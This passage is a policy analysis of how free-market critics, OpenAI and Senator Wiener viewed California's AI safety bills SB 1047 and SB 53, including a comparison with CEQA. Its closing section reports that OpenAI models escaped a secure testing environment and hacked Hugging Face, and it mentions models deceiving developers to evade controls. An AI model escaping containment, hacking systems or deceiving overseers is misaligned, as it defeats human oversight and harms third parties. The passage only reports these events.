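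Ball feared that the bill's disappointed supporters would form an "unholy alliance" with unions and other critics of the technology industry to pass something much broader. Alexander replied that a year earlier he would have told Ball not to worry, since the left would never have wanted to work with the bill's supporters. But sympathetic articles about the bill in socialist magazines had surprised him, and he now thought the two groups might become allies of convenience. Ball suggested that supporters instead break SB 1047 into smaller bills, perhaps one each on audits, whistleblowers and transparency.

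### Their views on SB 53

SB 53 followed Ball's suggestion quite closely. It had whistleblower protections and transparency rules, and its audit requirement was removed shortly before the final votes. Ball could not comment on it publicly until he left a job at the White House in mid-August 2025. In early September, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that he put the odds of Newsom signing it by the end of the month at about 75 percent. He doubted it would calm the public, who cared more about jobs and chatbots' effects on teenagers than about how companies reduced biological risks, but he said that "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

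Ball gave his full verdict on SB 53 in Hyperdimensional's *Turning a Blind Eye*, after Newsom had signed the bill. He described it as not very harmful and in many ways good. It was arguably among the lightest of eight AI bills that Newsom signed that session, and Ball thought some of the others were far more dangerous.

Of these bills, Ball most disliked AB 325, which covers software that uses competitors' data to help set prices. He thought its definitions were so loose that they could cover a shop that kept its rivals' prices in a spreadsheet. Offenders could face up to three years in prison or penalties of $6 million per violation. As with SB 1047, he interpreted the text as broadly as possible. The clause he quoted applies only when someone coerces another person into adopting a recommended price, though he was right that it does not define coercion.

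Ball worried that AB 853 would hurt start-ups. It forbids websites that host AI models from knowingly offering models that lack the labelling features required by an earlier law. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must also let users embed a hidden label in what they record. Ball liked the idea of such labels, but thought the law would burden small hardware companies just as AI was making new products possible. A third law, SB 243, requires companion chatbots to remind people that they are not human. Ball thought its wording could apply to characters in video games.

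Ball blamed his own side for some of this. He said libertarians in the technology industry had fought SB 53 because AI safety campaigners supported it, while paying little attention to more harmful laws.

Ball's approval of SB 53 is consistent with his support for reporting requirements for frontier models, which dates back to at least February 2024. The law has no liability rule to frighten developers of open models and creates no new AI regulator. California was still setting rules for companies across the country, but in the article he complained about that for AB 853 and not for SB 53. He seems to have objected to state regulation mainly when he also thought the regulation was bad.

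The searches for this report did not cover Mowshowitz's verdict on SB 53. They also left out anything either man wrote about the bills in 2026, so either may since have changed his mind. Mowshowitz had called SB 1047 "a transparency bill" at heart and said the government most needed to know what was going on inside AI companies. He would probably have welcomed SB 53, but regretted the loss of SB 1047's audits and of the Attorney General's power to ask a court to stop a dangerous release.

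SB 53 also counts against one of his predictions. He had called SB 1047 "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get", and a year later California passed a lighter one. He was more accurate in predicting that the state would add many rules on particular uses of AI, but the veto may have contributed little to that. Newsom, by his own count, had signed 17 other AI bills in the session when he vetoed SB 1047.

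The 2025 laws also fit poorly with Ball's theory of the growing regulator. A legislature passed the ones he thought worst without a Frontier Model Division to ask for them. He blamed "the stewards of the status quo", much as he had in his story about the teachers' unions, but they got these laws without the agency they were supposed to use in that story.

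## The Abundance Institute on SB 1047 and SB 53

Several people who shared Ball's objections to SB 1047 worked at the Abundance Institute, a think tank in Salt Lake City. Two of its staff, Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley, signed a letter against the bill in 2024, and Chilson criticised SB 53 a year later. Despite the institute's name, these criticisms are better evidence of what free-market technology analysts thought than of what Klein and Thompson's abundance movement thought.

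### Who runs and funds the institute

Chris Koopman founded the Abundance Institute and is its chief executive, according to Deseret News' *University of Utah partners with Abundance Institute* (2025). The institute gives 2024 as its founding year on LinkedIn, so its name predates Klein and Thompson's book. Koopman used to run the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, and most of his staff followed him from there. Before that, he directed technology policy at the Mercatus Center, where Ball later worked, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Christopher Koopman*. Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist who was once chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, also came from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, according to his biography on Congress's website, *About Neil* (2025).

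It is less clear who funds the institute. LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, calls it "Koch-backed" in its entry *Neil Chilson* but shows no grant. Circumstantial evidence also suggests Koch support. In an article for The American Prospect, the Revolving Door Project reported that the Charles Koch Foundation and the Huntsman Foundation set up the Utah State centre with a joint donation. Chilson once worked for Stand Together, part of Koch's philanthropic network, and the institute's LinkedIn profile lists the head of Stand Together Trust among its people without explaining his role. Civic Intelligence gives revenue of about $7.1 million in the 2024 filing of an Abundance Institute in North Logan, Utah, presumably the same body. That is generous funding for a new team of 12, but the figure does not identify the donors.

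The institute and the liberal abundance writers share many complaints. Koopman has objected that new power plants in Utah wait five to 15 years for permits, and he wants federal land set aside for energy projects without decade-long environmental reviews. Eli Dourado, the institute's chief economist in December 2024, told City Journal (2024) that the campaign for more housing was "kind of like abundance but only for housing". He also spoke at the Abundance 2024 conference, which drew centrist and conservative groups. In *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), Henry Burke of the Revolving Door Project saw such shared events as a sign that most supporters were comfortable in one political movement.

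Abundance commentators who share a platform can still disagree about the role of government. Koopman's model is the early World Wide Web, which grew explosively because it was free and unregulated, according to the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*. Dourado described himself as generally libertarian and worried that public research money crowds out private research. Klein, by contrast, had wanted more public research money, expert regulators and a safety standard that AI models must meet before release. An institute that hoped to repeat the web's unregulated growth was likely to oppose a bill that came close to setting such a standard.

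### The coalition letter and the "limited duty exemption"

Chilson and Barkley were two of the letter's ten signatories. The International Center for Law & Economics published it, apparently in June 2024. Most of the other signatories worked for free-market or conservative groups, such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute and ALEC Action. The signatories asked Wiener and the legislature to change SB 1047 substantially or withdraw it. They criticized the version with the $100 million threshold and the Frontier Model Division, so they wrote before the amendments of 15 August.

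They first objected to the "limited duty exemption", which they called the precautionary principle in legal form. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties if it could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities in a model before training it. The "positive safety determination" that Ball had attacked in February had the same condition.

The signatories wrote that this would require developers to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. But the exemption was optional. A developer that did not qualify for it could still train its model, as Mowshowitz had told Ball, if it took the precautions in the rest of the bill. Reasonably excluding a danger is also a lower standard than guaranteeing against it.

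The signatories still had a point about the largest models. An honest developer could hardly rule out dangerous abilities in a system more powerful than any it had tested, so in practice it would have had to accept all of the duties, including giving reasonable assurance of safety. That is close to what the signatories feared.

Dourado's remarks about engineering explain why people at the institute cared so much about the timing. He thought SpaceX succeeded because it built crude prototypes, flew them and learned from the results. He complained that nobody is allowed to do the same with nuclear reactors, because even a cheap experiment in the desert needs a full licence. A rule that makes developers prove a model safe before training it would restrict AI in the same way.

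SB 1047 was never that strict, and by the end of August the exemption was gone, so developers could learn from a trained model before they had to assess it. The signatories had also complained of criminal liability "for actions beyond their control". That was an exaggeration even in June, because the criminal penalty was for perjury, and the legislature removed that penalty in August.

### Cost, thresholds and open models

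The signatories also argued that SB 1047 would be expensive for "many AI companies", which would have to follow safety guidance from several sources and pay fees to fund the Frontier Model Division. They warned that losing even a few successful start-ups to other states could be costly for California's budget, which relies heavily on capital gains taxes.

The $100 million threshold is a good answer to most of this, because few companies had ever spent that much on training a model. Start-ups below the threshold had no compliance costs to avoid, and those above it could not have avoided them just by moving, as Wiener told Piper. The budget could still have suffered if founders misunderstood the bill and left anyway, but that would have been a reason to explain it better. In August the legislature removed the division that the fees were meant to fund. It kept the annual audit, which Mowshowitz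 considered the one real extra cost and the signatories did not mention.

Their third objection, to the threshold itself, was better. They pointed out that the cost of a training run is not always easy to state, and predicted that the division would search companies' accounts for models that should be covered. They also noted that computing power keeps getting cheaper. Suppose one company spent $110 million on a training run in June and prices fell by a tenth by December. A competitor could then train the same model for $99 million and have no obligations under the bill, while the first company would still be covered.

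The August amendments dealt with the prying division but did not fix this anomaly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had presented the fixed threshold as a protection for smaller firms because only the legislature could change it. But that also meant nobody else could have lowered it as prices fell. The signatories overstated the unfairness when they wrote that a company would be regulated "in perpetuity". The duties applied to a particular model, so the same company could later have trained a cheaper one without taking on any duties for it.

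This anomaly is an odd reason to withdraw the bill, though. If two identical models are equally dangerous, the obvious fix is to cover both. Newsom implied the same in his veto message. Dourado made a similar complaint about American law on supersonic flight over land, which restricts speed when the real nuisance is noise. He would allow any speed below a set noise level. The equivalent for AI would be a test of what a model can do. Wiener's first version of the bill included a somewhat similar performance test, which critics hated.

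Finally, the signatories objected that liability and the precautionary principle together would harm open-source AI. They were more careful about this than Ball had been in February, and acknowledged that the bill would not ban any existing open model. But they predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They also said that safety researchers depend on open models because outsiders can examine how those models work inside.

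This prediction conflicts with their point about falling prices. If a competitor could soon train an equally good model below the threshold, so could an open-source developer, and models as capable as the best of June 2024 would have become freely available after a delay. The bill would still have covered open models near the frontier of each later year. The objection therefore still applied after the August amendments, but with less force, as Ball's did. The harm to safety research would probably have been modest, because researchers could have kept studying slightly older models.

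Chilson's opinion of SB 1047 did not soften much after the amendments. In September 2025, he still described its rules for developers as vague and impossible to comply with. It is fair to call the rules vague, but developers could have complied with them, because the reasonable care standard required only what a careful developer could do.

### Chilson on other people's changes to a model

Chilson (2025), in *More on SB 53*, called the new bill "less onerous and problematic" than SB 1047 because it mostly required companies to explain what they were doing. He published the post in his newsletter shortly before the legislature's final votes, after an earlier post criticising the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. Two searches did not find the earlier post, so his reasons are unclear. The legislature had revised the definition more than once by then. An earlier analysis by the California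 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths, and the signed law sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Chilson's main drafting complaint was about transparency reports, which a large developer had to publish for each new frontier model and for "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. He asked whose modifications counted. If a company releases a model's weights and a stranger retrains it, the company may never hear about the change, and if it does, the stranger may be anonymous or refuse to answer questions. To Chilson, the bill seemed to require the company to update its report anyway or pay a fine. He proposed adding one sentence saying that changes by unaffiliated third parties create no new reporting duties for the original developer.

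The bill's supporters would have lost nothing by adding Chilson's sentence, since a report written by someone who knows nothing about the changes would be useless. But the danger was probably smaller than Chilson suggested. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* describes the signed law as requiring developers to publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. A company does not deploy a version that an outsider has made and released, so on the natural reading it does not have to publish a report for that version. It is unclear whether the legislature added Chilson's sentence or left developers to rely on that reading.

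A reader of the post noticed a different problem, with Chilson's claim that a company which merely adapts someone else's model has no duties under SB 53. The reader quoted a clause that counts the computing power of the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. If the original run counts against whoever does the fine-tuning, a small company could become a frontier developer by making minor changes to a very large open model. Chilson could reasonably have replied that another clause he quoted refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". The question did not arise under SB 1047 because it had separate limits for fine-tuning, one of the improvements made in August 2024.

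### Whistleblowers and the revenue threshold

Chilson was harsher about the whistleblower provisions, though he admitted he was not a labour lawyer. He said some people called SB 53 the "Can't Fire AI Doomers Act". As he read it, an employee facing dismissal could claim to be a whistleblower, show "reasonable cause" and get a court order that froze the decision for months. The order would stay in force during any appeal by the company. He feared companies would pay to settle weak claims.

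Chilson wanted employees to show some initial evidence that their warning had led to their dismissal. He also suggested limiting emergency orders to reinstatement and pay, making people who brought bad claims bear some of the cost, and letting companies appeal sooner. Requiring initial evidence seems sensible, because a company that closes a whole department has not necessarily punished anyone. But Chilson gave no example of employees abusing California's existing whistleblower laws, which he called "pretty robust". The signed law also requires more than a general fear of AI, because employees must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

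Chilson's other complaint, which is closer to the abundance argument, was about internal reporting. Large developers had to let employees report dangers anonymously and had to brief the board on the reports every quarter. Chilson thought plaintiffs' lawyers would use the briefings to show that directors had known about a problem, and that companies would respond with "box‑checking governance". He proposed keeping the briefings confidential from private litigants and sending most reports to a committee of the board.

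Klein would probably disagree, since he had expected the fear of embarrassing emails in court to make AI companies more careful. A company could plausibly become both more careful and more evasive. But SB 53 has no liability rule of its own, so hiding these records from people who sue would remove one of the few ways the law might help hold a negligent developer responsible.

Chilson also disliked the $500 million revenue threshold. He pointed out that around 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, have sales above that figure. He thought the law would discourage them from building frontier models, but conceded that nearly all of them would license a model from someone else regardless of the law. Stanford Law School names only five companies that the heavier duties affect in practice: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

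Chilson was more convincing when he wrote that a model "doesn’t become safer because a lean startup trained it". This restates the coalition's complaint about cost, and it applies better to SB 53, which exempts a start-up from the heavier duties no matter how powerful its model is. Chilson understood the politics of the exemption and expected California to narrow it later. He skipped CalCompute, the public computing cluster, because he did not think it mattered.

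### Whether Chilson opposed SB 53

Chilson thought SB 53's costs outweighed its benefits "for companies of all sizes". In the post he asked for "narrow fixes" that would keep the bill's transparency goals, but did not ask legislators to reject it or Newsom to veto it. He said that if there was no time for the fixes, they should come first in any later bill. This was a much milder demand than the one he had signed in 2024. Ball, who had made similar objections to SB 1047, viewed SB 53 more favorably than Chilson did and found it good in many ways.

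It is also unclear whether the legislature addressed any of Chilson's points about whistleblowers. The late changes recorded by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection were probably not a response to him, because his post already accounted for one of them, the higher revenue threshold. The searches did not cover what he has said about SB 53 since it took effect in January 2026. Experience with the law could by now have shown whether his most testable prediction, that employees would use its protections to avoid dismissal, was right.

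### Kevin Frazier

Kevin Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. On 1 October, two days after Newsom signed SB 53, he discussed the law in a dedicated episode of *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2025). It is unclear what he argued, because the episode has no published transcript and the one search for his own writing on SB 53 failed. He has also interviewed Wiener for Lawfare, but his questions there do not amount to a judgement.

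Lawfare's page for the episode describes Frazier as a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute and an adjunct research fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute. Publications often update such biographies, so he may have joined the Abundance Institute after the episode. Until someone establishes when he joined, anything he said about SB 53 that week counts as his own opinion, not the institute's.

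## Whether the bills resemble California's environmental review law

On 11 August 2025, seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane, warned him against inadvertently creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA is the law that abundance writers complain about most. The comparison was awkward for Wiener, who had been trying to weaken CEQA for more than a decade. If the comparison was accurate, he was now creating a similar law for AI.

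### OpenAI's letter

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a similar framework, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not name SB 53. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code, and it already had a federal agreement, so it would have qualified on both grounds. Lehane also wanted small developers exempted from rules that larger companies could bear more easily. He mentioned CEQA in one sentence, as a warning of how California could fall behind other states or countries.

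OpenAI (2025) explained the comparison the next day, writing that CEQA made it "dramatically harder" to build homes because its broader effects "weren't well understood". This is a reasonable argument, and SB 53's mild text does not refute it, since CEQA's text once looked mild too. But OpenAI did not name a provision of SB 53 whose effects might grow in the same way. Lehane worried about a liability regime that would drive small developers out of the state, which matches the fears about SB 1047 better than anything in SB 53. The version of SB 53 then before the legislature already limited its heavier duties to companies with more than $100 million in revenue.

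OpenAI's proposed solution would also have done more than remove duplication. Nathan Calvin, who had campaigned for SB 1047, was by then at Encode, a three-person non-profit that co-sponsored SB 53. He told Fortune (2025) that the proposal might have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key safety and transparency requirements. He criticized it publicly only after the signing, partly because Lehane had claimed on LinkedIn that OpenAI "worked to improve" the bill. Calvin had lobbied for the bill, but his objection is sound, because a company can voluntarily agree to let federal experts test its models without promising to publish anything, and SB 53 mostly requires publication.

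The legislature granted a small part of the request. The signed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's if they are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that opts to follow a federal rule and then breaks it also breaks California's law. The bill offers no such option for the published framework or the transparency reports, and signing the European code does not count as compliance.

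### Who took up the comparison

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, developed the argument a month later in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025), slightly misquoting the phrase as the "CEQA of AI innovation". He conceded that SB 53 was more modest than SB 1047. But he noted that CEQA had also seemed simple when Governor Ronald Reagan signed it in 1970, and it went on to tie the state up in long legal battles. He wrote that AI companies saw SB 53 as the start of a slippery slope, and asked how far legislators could go before their biggest source of tax revenue began to leave.

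Albergotti did not say how SB 53 would produce the legal battles. The industry was also less united than he suggested. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, as he noted, and a Meta spokesman told Zeff that it was a step towards the balanced regulation Meta wanted (*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, 2025).

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made a complaint closer to Bagley's. Albergotti quoted one of its analysts as saying that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". In a letter reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the group added that developers would have to plan for every conceivable misuse and that start-ups would suffer most. The point about paperwork is fair, but the one about start-ups was weak by the final votes because the legislature had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million.

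No liberal abundance writer is known to have answered OpenAI. The closest thing to a reply came from Dean Ball, who had argued in 2024 that a new AI regulator would look for more to regulate. He told Zeff that SB 53 was a "victory for reasonable voices". He wasn't discussing CEQA, but he probably wouldn't have said this if he expected the bill to become another CEQA.

### Wiener's record on building

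On his website, Scott Wiener calls himself "the Original Abundance Leader". He blames shortages of homes, energy and health care on leaders who chose "to tolerate delays, to prioritize process" and to give special interests too much power. Mother Jones (2025) described him as something of a celebrity among people who follow housing policy, and said he had discussed policy on Klein's podcast in 2023.

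His record supports the title. In 2012, as a San Francisco supervisor, he fought to streamline the city's use of CEQA. His first bill as a state senator, SB 35, became law in 2017. It requires cities that have fallen behind on their housing targets to approve projects that meet written standards. CEQA covers only discretionary decisions, since an environmental study can't change an approval that officials are required to give. SB 35 therefore removed the study as well as the hearing for these projects.

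Wiener used similar methods elsewhere. He wrote laws to speed up student housing and homes on church land, and to exempt rapid bus and light rail projects from CEQA. Another of his laws requires cities to issue permits for simple solar panels immediately through an app. In 2025 he proposed SB 607, which his website calls the biggest legislative change to CEQA ever proposed, and parts of it passed that summer with two budget bills, AB 130 and SB 131. The writer Richard Hanania reports in *Scott Wiener on the YIMBY Victory in California* that when they discussed those reforms, Wiener mentioned that a San Franciscan with a rotting porch must go through several steps to show that repairing it will not harm the environment.

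The website says little about AI. Under technology, Wiener lists CalCompute and a law on net neutrality, but not SB 1047. He includes two failed housing bills, SB 827 and SB 50, so SB 1047's failure does not explain its omission. He seems to have thought of AI safety as a separate cause that abundance supporters might not welcome on the list.

### How he came to write SB 1047

Wiener says he took up AI because constituents asked him to. The people at the dinners and salons he attended in 2023 feared that models might soon carry out cyberattacks, help make biological weapons or go rogue, according to Mission Local (2026). In an October 2025 podcast interview, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (2025), he said that some of the guests worked at AI companies and worried that the public was relying on promises those companies could break.

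Scott Wiener expected SB 1047 to be an ordinary technology bill, with some opposition and bargaining. He sent the public outline to investors and senior technology people, including some he thought would dislike it, and said of the response that "you could hear a pin drop". He said he also sent drafts to people who later opposed the bill, and that a few of them had called it reasonable. He would not name them, so readers cannot check this. The fight began about three months after he introduced the bill, when several large accounts on X attacked it.

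Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published shortly before the Assembly vote, gave a much less flattering account. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name", and he traced Wiener's sympathies to money from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy had given the centre nearly $10 million. It had also been the first institutional funder of the campaign for more housing, with about $5 million in grants, including $500,000 that had gone to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills.

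The grants are good evidence that the two causes shared donors and probably friends, but poor evidence of why Wiener acted, since Ball did not show that the housing grants came with any request about AI. Ball also called Wiener an "avowed statist", which doesn't fit well with Wiener's best-known laws, which stop local governments from blocking private construction.

### What he gave up

In August 2024 Wiener was still negotiating over SB 1047. In an interview with Kevin Frazier, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), he defended the Frontier Model Division as a small office that would receive reports and, after a few years, adjust the computing threshold. But he said he was "not wedded to" it, and ten days later it was no longer in the bill. He was firmer about testing. He had told Piper that the companies already claimed to be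 doing it or planning to.

After the veto, he started SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. He waited for the working group's report before adding the transparency rules. He said the liability approach "didn't fly".

Wiener's description of the law in October 2025 was not quite accurate. He said a company with no safety policy could say so publicly and accept the embarrassment. In fact, the law requires large developers to write a framework and comply with it. A company could still write a very thin one, because the law lists the topics to cover but leaves the answers to the developer. Wiener also said that smaller developers must publish a summary of their safety policy, but the law requires them to publish only a short notice about each model.

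### Whether he has explained the difference

Wiener has apparently never directly explained why he would loosen rules on builders while adding rules for AI developers. In 2025, Frazier praised Wiener's work on housing and transit and asked why he had spent so much political capital on AI, and Wiener answered by talking about his district. In the 2024 interview, housing came up only when Wiener invited AI developers from Iowa to move to San Francisco and then apologised for the cost of homes there.

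Later in the 2025 interview, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein asked how CalCompute could avoid becoming another high-speed rail project. Wiener agreed that California had a habit of "erecting unnecessary obstacles just because". He found it humiliating that Texas and Florida produced more clean energy than California. Neither Wiener nor the hosts raised the possibility that SB 53 might become one of those obstacles.

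His other remarks suggest two possible explanations. One is that he judges rules by the size of the danger they address. He told Frazier in 2024 that "life is about risk", and that trying to eliminate it could do harm by undermining innovation. He used the phrase again in 2025, telling Zeff that the ceiling might fall on you even if you never left your basement. An abundance writer could accept this. If every precaution can do some harm, it makes sense to exempt a block of flats from environmental review but require some care from a company whose product might help someone make a biological weapon.

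The other explanation is about whom Wiener trusts. He told Zeff that the technology industry should not regulate itself, because capitalism can create great prosperity but also do harm without sensible rules. Yet his housing laws don't let property developers, who are also capitalists, regulate themselves either. Developers must still follow building codes and zoning standards, but once a project meets those standards, the laws prevent other people from demanding more.

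That makes his position consistent, provided his AI bills do not grant the same kind of power. We can check this by comparing the steps a building goes through under CEQA with the steps a model goes through under each bill.

### An apartment building under CEQA

Suppose a company wanted to build 80 flats on a car park in 2024, and the city could refuse permission. The city could not decide until it had complied with CEQA, California's environmental review law. If no exemption applied, its planners would first briefly study whether the building might significantly affect the environment, which includes traffic, noise and air quality as well as wildlife.

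If the answer was no, the city could say so in a brief document and end its review. But if there was substantial evidence for even a "fair argument" that the building might do significant harm, the city had to prepare a full environmental impact report, even if other evidence suggested it wouldn't. The report would describe the harm, possible ways to reduce it and alternatives to the project. The public would then have at least 30 days to comment on the draft, and the city would have to answer the comments in writing. The company would usually pay for the consultants who did the work.

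After the review, the city could still approve a building that would do serious harm, but it would have to require feasible measures to reduce the harm and explain why the benefits outweighed whatever remained. So CEQA is mainly a law about information. Its drafters hoped that officials would make better decisions if they and the voters knew what harm a project would do.

After the city approved the flats, a neighbour, union or environmental group that had objected during the review usually had 30 days to sue. The court would decide whether the city had studied the project properly, not whether the flats were a good idea. If the study fell short, the judge could cancel the approval and require more work on the report. Challengers could often recover their legal fees if they won, and seldom had to pay the other side's if they lost. Banks dislike lending to a project that may lose its permit,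 so even a weak case could stop construction if it lasted a year or two.

AB 130 has exempted many urban apartment buildings from this process since mid-2025. The process as it stood before AB 130 is still the right comparison, because OpenAI and Albergotti were warning about that version.

### A new model under the two bills

The answers for an AI model are quite different, although SB 1047 comes closer to CEQA than SB 53 does.

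| | Flats under CEQA | Model under SB 1047 | Model under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is approval needed first? | Yes, from the city | No | No |
| Who can sue over the project? | Neighbours, unions, campaign groups and others | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |
| What can cause delay? | The study, public comments and lawsuits | Precautions before training, tests before release, a court order | Very little, since reports can appear on release day |
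| Who sets the standard? | State law and the city, then a judge | The developer, then a judge applying reasonable care | The developer |
| What are the main costs? | Consultants, lawyers, and interest on loans and land | Testing, yearly audits and possible damages | Staff time and fines of up to $1 million |

SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers before they trained a model and before they released it, but they would not have needed an official's approval at either point. They would have had 30 days to tell the Attorney General about a new model, according to thezvi. They would also have had to keep their safety and security protocol for five years after they stopped offering the model, according to the National Law Review.

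SB 1047 did allow for a CEQA-like delay, because the Attorney General could have asked a judge to stop a release. But only the Attorney General, a statewide elected official with many other duties, would have had that power. Under CEQA, anyone living next to a car park can ask a judge to stop flats being built on it. Neighbours bear the noise and lose the parking, while most of the people who would have lived in the flats do not know that they have lost anything. By contrast, if an Attorney General blocked a useful model, its users would complain.

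The better case against SB 1047 is that a developer might have delayed its own releases. A judge would decide only afterwards what "reasonable care" had required, so a cautious legal department might have kept asking for another month of tests. Critics could have cited Wiener's own housing laws against him, since SB 35 replaces officials' judgement with standards that a builder can read in advance. His best defence would have been Amodei's point that the science was still too young for fixed standards.

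SB 53 removes even that worry. A developer can publish its transparency report as part of the system card (a technical description of the model) that most large companies already release. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and keeps the original for five years. Large developers send the state summaries of their internal risks every three months by default, but they can choose another reasonable schedule.

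Outsiders have almost no power over a release. Anyone can report a critical safety incident, but the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that published nothing would face no fine under it. An employee who works on catastrophic risk can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. The model stays on sale while the case continues, though the judge can protect the employee's job during that time.

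In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). It is unclear whether the accusation was right. The group could have asked a court to suspend the release under a law like CEQA, but under SB 53 it could only publish its complaint and hope that the Attorney General would act.

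The public cost is also small. The Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. That estimate assumed the department would handle the incident reports, a job that later went to the Office of Emergency Services. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so a company of that size would worry more about the publicity.

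### The real resemblance

SB 53 does resemble CEQA in one important way, because both rely on disclosure. Under CEQA, a city can approve a harmful building if it explains its decision, and SB 53 lets an AI developer release a risky model on much the same terms. Someone who thinks CEQA's original mistake was to expect good documents to produce good decisions has reason to be sceptical of both laws.

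Environmental reports and SB 53 frameworks are likely to go wrong in opposite ways, though. Environmental reports grow because any gap can become a lawsuit, so cities study everything a hostile lawyer might mention. A developer under SB 53 has little to fear from saying too little, but it breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, so its safest course is to promise nothing very specific. The accusation against OpenAI was possible only because the company had made a commitment clear enough to check. If frameworks get vaguer over the next few years, the abundance complaint about empty procedure will apply to SB 53, even though the law still won't have delayed anything.

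### How CEQA grew, and whether SB 53 could

OpenAI's argument was about the future, so comparing the texts does not settle it. CEQA is a strong example of a law that outgrew its authors' intentions. As passed in 1970, it seemed to be about the government's own projects, such as roads and dams, and it did not mention lawsuits by neighbours. In 1972 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors* that it also covered private projects that needed a public permit. The case was about a development of condominiums and shops in a mountain resort. The judges said the law should be read to protect the environment as fully as its words reasonably allowed. The legislature wrote the ruling into the statute within months, and in 1974 the court helped establish the low threshold for requiring a full report.

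The law kept growing for decades. In 2023 an appeal court held that the University of California should have studied the noise students might make before it built housing for them in Berkeley. The legislature reversed that rule, and the university won in the state Supreme Court in 2024, but by then the project had been delayed by more than a year.

A few features of SB 53 resemble CEQA's beginnings. The act tells courts to interpret it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", much as the judges in 1972 decided to interpret CEQA. It also preserves people's rights under existing law. California's unfair competition law lets people who have lost money sue over business practices that violate other statutes, and a lawyer might argue that ignoring a published framework is such a practice. Wiener might not mind such lawsuits. In October 2025 he said that the lack of private lawsuits made laws like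 his "a little bit harder to enforce", and that such lawsuits were very hard to get through the legislature. So he seems to have accepted their absence, the biggest difference between SB 53 and CEQA, for political reasons, not because his work on housing had taught him to distrust them.

Even so, a court would find it much harder to expand SB 53 the way judges expanded CEQA. In 1972, the judges extended an existing duty to a permit that the county already had to issue. California issues no permit for an AI model, so there is no approval for a neighbour to challenge or a judge to cancel. The legislature also wrote that "only" the Attorney General may sue for the penalties, while the original CEQA did not say who could sue. Even if a court allowed a private suit, the plaintiff would need to have lost money, which CEQA does not require. Cities also cannot add their own requirements, because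 SB 53 overrides local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks.

The act is more likely to grow through legislation than through court rulings. The legislature wrote in the act's findings that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed". The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. In February 2026 Wiener, who was running for Congress, predicted that the audits dropped from his bill could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also said the law would make a good national standard, but admitted that after a month it was too soon to judge whether it worked.

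Growth of this kind should worry an abundance writer less than the court rulings did, because legislators would have to vote for it in public and could estimate the costs first. A yearly audit would add expense without giving anyone a veto. The comparison with CEQA would become fair if California made developers wait for an official or an auditor to approve each release and let outsiders sue over the approval.

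### OpenAI asks for more

In August 2026, a year after its warning, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. The month before, its models had escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI proposed that the law require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

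CEQA's critics complain that it covers far too much, but SB 53 may have covered too little in the case of the hack. It defines most critical safety incidents by death, injury or catastrophic damage, so an attack that hurt nobody and cost less than $1 billion might not count. The attack could still count if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls, provided this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

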